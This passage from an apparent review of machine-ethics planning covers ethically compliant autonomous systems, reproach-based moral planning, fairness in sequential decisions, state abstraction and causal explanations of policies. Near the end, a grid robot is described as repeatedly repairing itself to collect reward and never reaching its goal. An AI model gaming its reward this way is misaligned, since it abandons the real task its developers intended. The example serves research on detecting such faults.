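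### An objection from Manchester and Newcastle

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object that an ECAS applies a single moral principle and may find no moral solution. Their planner compares the available policies and picks the one least open to moral criticism afterwards.

The idea comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who suggested judging a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, people can later reproach it for passing up the chance to save lives. If it does the research and fails, they can't reproach it, because the risk was reasonable at the time. A policy is open to reproach in a given outcome if another policy could have turned out better and was expected to be better.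 *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), by the same four researchers, had already applied this test to single decisions. It stresses that the reproach is for a flaw in the decision, not mere regret.

For each moral theory, the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes open to reproach, and it chooses the policy with the lowest sum. Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simple version, Hal has to survive for two hours and has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. The two theories, utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing, rank equally.

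| | Wait | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Only Carla dies | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both die | 0 | 0.10 |
| Expected deaths | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Reproach from utilitarianism | 0.84 | 0 |
| Reproach from the ban on stealing | 0 | 1.00 |
| Total reproach | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Hal should therefore wait, although this leads to more expected deaths.

In a more detailed version, the answer is the opposite. Hal has to last 200 minutes, with a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes, and he may be arrested on the way to Carla's house. If the planner weighs Hal's and Carla's welfare equally, it chooses stealing, with a score of 0.109. Adding the ban on stealing raises the score to 0.237, but the planner still chooses stealing. If the ban allows theft with compensation, Hal leaves Carla the larger of two possible sums, and the score is 0.147. If the planner ranks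 Carla's welfare above Hal's, he waits.

The ban adds only 0.128 to the score for stealing, compared with 1 in the simple version. This equals 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4, the chance that Hal survives two ten-minute steps and avoids arrest. The figure is probably low because he usually dies or gets caught before he can take anything. But someone who believed in an absolute ban on stealing is unlikely to find the plan less objectionable because the thief would probably collapse on the way.

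This method always has an answer because some policy always has the lowest score, but that score may still be high. Kolker and colleagues also give the task more weight than an ECAS does. When the system has a practical goal, their planner discards every policy whose expected cost exceeds a budget before comparing the rest morally. Comparing outcomes is also slow. Kolker and colleagues expect the time it takes to grow exponentially, and recommend the current version for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Their own problem had 286 combinations of state and time.

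### Joining principles

The complaint about a single principle is only partly fair, because Svegliato and colleagues had already suggested that developers could settle conflicts between stakeholders by joining several principles with "and". But a policy must then satisfy all of them, so adding a principle can rule out policies but never make new ones acceptable.

Joining principles works well when they overlap, but when they conflict, the strictest one can rule out an action that another requires. In the earlier example of the two drivers, act utilitarianism with zero tolerance requires the action that leaves one driver worse off by 3, and the Golden Rule with a tolerance of 1 forbids it. A system that must obey both has no solution. Raising the utilitarian tolerance to 2 would allow the car to do nothing, and raising the Golden Rule's tolerance to 3 would allow it to act, so someone still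 has to decide which principle to relax.

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) describes a way to resolve such conflicts. If no plan satisfies all of an agent's values, the agent finds which groups of values it can satisfy together and chooses among those groups. The values come in ranked sets, and the lower sets matter only if the higher ones don't decide the choice. An ECAS could similarly drop its lowest-ranked principle whenever it found no solution.

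In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) criticize another group's use of fixed rankings like these. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but that does not mean a child's welfare outweighs a promise in every situation. The objection also applies to the rankings Kolker and colleagues use.

Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss systems that maximize an ordinary reward under ethical constraints, though they do not name ECAS. They argue that one such system has no separate standard for judging its behaviour moral, because it mixes game points with moral penalties. This criticism mostly does not apply to an ECAS, which keeps the two apart. However, an ECAS's moral principle only passes or fails a policy, so it cannot be used to choose between two policies that fail. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically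 Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a similar design, with a constraint written in a logic of obligation, and say that they do not yet deal with conflicts between norms.

The new frameworks do contain the numbers needed to rank failures. A developer could find the policy with the smallest worst loss by looking for the lowest tolerance at which the Golden Rule has a solution. In the merging experiment with the added accident risk, that tolerance is 0.50 and the policy is to continue every time. The car would have followed the same policy with no ethics, which is a good reason not to put the car on the road.

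### Stopping to think

This supports the other reply to Kolker and colleagues. Nashed and colleagues see a benefit in an ECAS being able to fail to find a solution, because the failure gives developers a chance to "stop and rethink" the design and to ask whether an autonomous system should do the job at all. This argument is convincing at design time. If a planner always returned its least bad policy, developers could miss that every option was unacceptable, unless somebody checked the policy's score.

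The reply is weaker once the system is in use. With a complete and correct model, the planner would find the problem before the car left home. But roads close and other road users turn up unexpectedly, so a car may have to plan again halfway through a merge. If it then finds no solution, it cannot simply do nothing, because standing still in a moving lane affects the drivers behind and may itself break the moral principle.

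*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes states in which a series of corrective actions can bring a system's unacceptable behaviour back to acceptable behaviour from states in which none can. An ECAS that found no solution in a state of the first kind could follow a recovery plan rather than stop. Its moral principle would have to allow for this, since a rule that every action must pass would also forbid a recovery that began with a small violation.

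Other researchers want people to settle such conflicts as they arise. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) calls for systems that can negotiate between conflicting ethical preferences during operation, and Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, propose resolving conflicts through interaction between the system and a person. This could suit a care robot deciding whether to wake a patient for medicine, since it can usually ask a nurse. A merging car has only a second or two, so its developers would have to choose a fallback in advance and test how it affects other drivers too.

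## What the guarantee leaves out, and tools for checking the model

An ECAS that finds a solution obeys its moral principle, but only in the world its developer described. If the map omits a school, the policy can satisfy every constraint and still send the car past it at 35 miles per hour. Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge this in the ethics statement at the end of their paper. The main one of its three warnings is that a system can comply only as well as its task model, ethical framework and ethical context allow. They therefore advise developers to keep seeking feedback from the people who deal with the system, in as many different situations as possible.

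They also want developers to publish what the moral requirements cover. If a car's ethical framework considers pedestrians but not wildlife, the owner's manual should mention this so that someone who lives near a forest knows not to rely on the car to slow down for deer.

Finally, they warn that the method does not determine which moral theory to use, and that developers should not base that choice on how easy a theory is to program. This advice is hard to follow because the simplest frameworks take the least work to build and solve.

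### Approximations that nobody checks

In their paper on moral communities, Nashed and colleagues compare two ways of making a planning problem manageable. Developers can use an approximate algorithm, whose errors mathematicians understand fairly well, or they can leave things out of the model. No standard governs what they leave out, nobody can predict how much harm the omissions will do, and developers rarely explain them to users.

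Their example is a program that plans healthy meals. It finds the best menu for nutrition but ignores allergies, religious rules, the price of ingredients and whether the user also has to feed children. The menu is optimal in the model, but a user with a nut allergy may be unable to eat it. Nashed and colleagues argue that the problem is still as complicated as before, because people will judge the menu with all these things in mind. The program has only approximated the problem, though developers tend to think such omissions simplify it. They expect ethical decisions to suffer most, because these depend on more varied considerations than AI researchers are used to.

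They suggest that researchers catalogue what current models leave out and why. For example, a variable may be hard to measure or have so many possible values that including it would make the model too large. They also want standards for particular kinds of system, like those in aviation and medicine. For a small problem, a developer could start with a very full model, solve reduced versions of it and publish the differences. But most full models are too large to solve, so outsiders would have to rely on the developer's account of what is missing.

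Nashed and his coauthors don't think developers can easily get the missing information about what matters to the people around a particular system. Results from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about dilemmas for self-driving cars, are too general to provide it. Developers would have to meet those people, perhaps with help from social scientists.

### Fairness and rules for acting

*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) compares this line of work with research on algorithmic fairness, which mostly concerns systems that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Fairness researchers often ask whether a system's errors fall equally on different groups. If a tool wrongly labels 20% of harmless defendants as dangerous in one group and 40% in another, it fails this test. Researchers in ethical decision-making ask instead whether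 a system's actions follow a set of rules in every situation.

A test for equal treatment across groups can miss a system that breaks a rule equally often for every group, and a test for rule compliance can miss one that keeps all its rules but puts every burden on the same people.

The paper's running example is a power plant that supplies several neighbourhoods. Its state includes the price of power (low, normal or high), each neighbourhood's demand, and whether the plant is meeting that demand. At each step the plant can raise or lower the price and cut off any combination of neighbourhoods. The reward function penalises outages, high prices and surplus power.

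A coarse model can harm people here even if the planner makes no mistakes. If the model has only low and high prices, the plant will sometimes charge the high price when a normal price would have been enough. Modelling too few neighbourhoods causes a similar problem. If four neighbourhoods need 30 megawatts each and the plant can supply 100, it only has to cut off one of them. But if the developer has combined them into two districts of 60, the smallest cut in the model is a whole district, so the optimal plan leaves twice as many people without power.

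A more detailed model would not solve every problem. Suppose one neighbourhood often has shortages because the authorities have neglected its infrastructure, and that neglect follows racial lines. The model may have exactly the right probabilities, and cutting power there may really be the cheapest way to balance the network. The plan is then optimal in the real world too, as measured by the reward function, but it adds to an existing injustice. Leaving race out of the state does not prevent this, because the neighbourhood can act as a proxy for race.

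Nashed and colleagues say that fairness is seldom useful as a constraint on a planner, because the state rarely includes attributes such as race. The power plant could be an exception, because its occupancy measures show how often each neighbourhood is expected to be without power. Someone would first have to suspect a problem, but a developer could then use census data to decide which two neighbourhoods to compare, and limit the gap between them with a linear inequality.

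### The difficulty of an audit

An auditor can test a prediction tool on a computer, using past cases. Planners are harder to audit because their worst mistakes tend to occur where the model differs from the world, and may appear only once the system starts acting. An auditor of a self-driving car would need the car, its policy, and the software that turns sensor readings into states and actions into movements. The public and regulators may not know which machines use planners.

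Developers can check beforehand what the policy does in difficult states, or calculate the probability that a given neighbourhood will lose power in the next year. They can also simulate the policy with different transition probabilities, in case the original ones were wrong. The last check is probably the most useful because it allows for errors in the model, but even it cannot reveal a state factor that nobody included.

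Nashed and colleagues describe researchers as "almost completely in the dark" about how their systems affect the world outside the model. When they wrote this in January 2023, they knew of no ethical decision-making system in real use, although public bodies and companies were already using predictive systems designed to be fair.

They still prefer adding constraints to editing rewards, partly because a constraint can guarantee what a system does in each case, unless the constraint applies only to an average. Writing a rule down also exposes moral assumptions that would be hidden in a reward function, and lets people without technical training discuss them. Residents could argue, for example, about whether two power cuts a year are too many.

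However, constraints take more skill to design and program, and finding the right one is about as hard as choosing a definition of fairness. According to the paper, most developers still edit rewards, which is the easiest method but the least effective.

### Planning with fewer states

Developers often leave things out because a full model would take too long to solve. Each new state factor multiplies the number of states. If each neighbourhood in the power plant's model has three possible levels of demand, and the plant may or may not be meeting that demand, then adding a neighbourhood multiplies the number of states by six. Ten neighbourhoods and three prices give 181 million states.

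In *Solving Markov Decision Processes with Partial State Abstractions*, Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues describe a planner that works in detail only where it needs to. Before the task begins, the planner sorts the states into groups and treats each group as a single state, using weighted averages of its members' rewards and transition probabilities. It solves this smaller problem to get a rough policy, in which all the states in a group share one action. Whenever the system enters a new group, the planner splits that group, and perhaps a few other important ones, back into their original states. It leaves the other groups intact, solves the resulting problem, and updates the actions for the group the system has just entered.

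They tested this planner on a simulated satellite that photographs places on Earth under changing weather. The largest problem had 432 combinations of satellite position and camera direction, and four places with four possible weather levels each, for a total of 110,592 states. A fifth place would have multiplied this by four. Grouping states reduced the 110,592 to 768.

The simplest strategy split only the current group. Two others also split certain nearby groups that contained places to photograph or lay on the way to them. With these two, the satellite earned nearly as much reward as with full planning. On large problems, planning was several orders of magnitude faster, taking minutes rather than hours, but some of the full problems were too big to solve, so the comparison relies on projected times. In one example with 45,927 states, solving each mixed problem took less than 1% of the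 time the full one took.

The best strategy seemed to depend on how the places were arranged, so in *Selecting the Partial State Abstractions of MDPs* (2022), Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues trained a controller to choose the level of detail while the system runs. The controller learns by deep reinforcement learning and is scored on both the quality of the policy and the time spent planning. Its inputs are quick summaries of where the rewards are and how the states connect. On a standard benchmark, it did better than several simpler methods and a strong hand-written rule.

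### What grouping could hide from a moral constraint

Faster planning could allow a model to include more morally relevant details. The satellite paper does not discuss moral constraints, however, and its method suggests that grouping states could also hide such details. The paper proves a lower limit on how well the policy will do at its task if the states in each group have similar rewards and transition probabilities. On the city street described earlier, light and heavy traffic meet this condition perfectly, because traffic does not affect how long the car takes. A planner that considered only the task could therefore group them without doing any worse at it. In the fairness paper, Nashed and colleagues warn more generally that situations can be almost equivalent for the task but very different ethically.

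Suppose the planner groups light and heavy traffic together, so the car must choose its speed without regard to traffic. With penalties of 5 in light traffic and 20 in heavy, and a tolerance of 2, its best policy is to drive at 25 half the time and at 15 otherwise. The average penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2, so the policy counts as moral. The policy from the detailed model had the same average penalty but always slowed the car to 15 in heavy traffic, while this one drives at 25 in heavy traffic half the time. If traffic is actually heavy 40% of the time rather than 20%, the average penalty is 4, twice the tolerance.

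An absolute ban on driving at 25 in heavy traffic would also cause trouble. If the ban covers any group that contains a forbidden state, the car must drive at 15 on every trip. If it covers only groups made up entirely of forbidden states, the car may drive at 25 past a crowd.

The planner splits the group that the car is in, so it would normally account for the crowd in front of the car. Further ahead, it might choose a road that it would have avoided with more detail. Each new plan would also start with the full tolerance, unless the developer subtracted the penalties from earlier in the trip. If planning takes too long, the system falls back on the rough policy, in which light and heavy traffic still share one action.

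A developer could reduce these risks by always splitting groups that contain forbidden states or neglected duties, though this would add some planning time. The strategies in the satellite test would not do this, because they search for places that earn rewards.

### Finding the causes of an action

Even the developer of a detailed model may not know why its policy chooses a particular action. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues point out that explaining a sequence of decisions raises problems that explaining a single decision does not. For example, a car may turn left now only to reach a road it will need ten minutes later.

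In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, including Claudia Goldman and Zilberstein, look for the parts of an MDP that caused an action. They published a longer version, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025.

They begin by turning the MDP into a structural causal model, a set of variables and equations that show how some variables affect others. The model treats certain variables as fixed background, just as someone explaining a house fire would not normally list the oxygen in the air as a cause. They build two such models for an MDP. One goes from the state factors to the state, then to the action that the existing policy prescribes. The other follows the Bellman equation from rewards and transition probabilities, through the values of states,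 to the choice of action, and can show whether a different reward would have led to a different action.

A set of variables is a cause of an action if it meets two conditions. First, changing those variables can change the action, if necessary with changes to some other variables too. Second, if the set keeps its original values, the action stays the same whether or not those other variables change.

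Suppose a car drives slowly whenever traffic is heavy or a school is letting out, and both are true now. Lighter traffic alone would not change the car's speed, because the school would still be letting out. But if the school were not letting out, the car would speed up in light traffic and stay slow in heavy traffic. Heavy traffic is therefore a cause of the slow driving, and by the same reasoning, so is the school letting out.

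Each cause also has a responsibility score of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of other variables that had to change. Here n is 1, so both causes score 0.5. On a day when the school was shut, heavy traffic would score 1. The main algorithm, MeanRESP, averages over the possible alternative values, so it can give scores in between.

One of their examples shows how this could help a developer find a mistake. A robot on a grid can travel to any of four goals with different rewards, and it can stop for repairs on the way. When the robot loses 1 point for each repair, it turns left at a certain junction because of the rewards at goals 1 and 3. When it earns 2 points for each repair, it still turns left, but the reward at goal 1 is no longer a cause, because the robot now goes to a repair site and repairs itself repeatedly to collect points, never reaching goal 1. Its move at the junction is the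 same in both cases, so a developer could detect the mistake there only from the list of causes.

The method can only choose among variables in the model, so it cannot report that a car ignored cyclists if no variable represents them. It would also need to be extended somewhat to explain an ECAS, where the true reason for a slow speed is often that the moral principle rules out a faster one. The 2025 version focuses on policies that always take the same action in a given state, but notes that its notation could in theory cover MDPs with constraints.

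### What people thought of the explanations

For the 2022 paper, 189 people in the United States and Canada watched three short clips of a simulated car changing speed and lanes on a highway. For each clip, they ranked seven explanations of what the car had done. The causal method produced four of these, one each based on state factors, rewards, transition probabilities and future states. The other three came from older methods that used state factors, rewards or probabilities. All seven used the same sentence template.

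People preferred causal explanations to those from an older method whenever both used the same kind of information. In one case, the older method's only explanation for a move to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation also included that the car was two seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty.

Nashed writes on *Current Projects* that users overwhelmingly preferred the causal explanations. But in the full ranking, explanations from the older method based on state factors ranked above causal explanations based on rewards and probabilities, so the kind of information mattered as well as how the method selected it. These preferences did not vary with age, gender or how often people drove. The journal version adds a second study on whether preferences depend on how much control a person has over the car.

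Preference is a reasonable measure of whether the method helps passengers, who mainly want to understand what the car is doing. It is weaker evidence that the method would help a developer or an auditor, since nobody in the 2022 study had to find a fault or predict what the car would do next.

### The cost of an explanation

In the worst case, the time MeanRESP takes to explain an action by its state factors grows as $2^{2|F|}\,|D(F)|$, where |F| is the number of state factors and |D(F)| is the number of possible combinations of their values. For ten factors with three values each, this is about 62 billion, and an eleventh such factor would multiply it by 12. In practice the search usually stops much earlier. Developers can save more time by testing only a sample of the alternatives, or by limiting how many other variables may change at once, but they may miss causes that appear only when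 several variables change together.

Nashed and colleagues mention in the journal version that MeanRESP could also explain a simplified MDP with grouped states. That would take less computation, but if the planner had grouped light and heavy traffic together, the explanation could never include the crowd.
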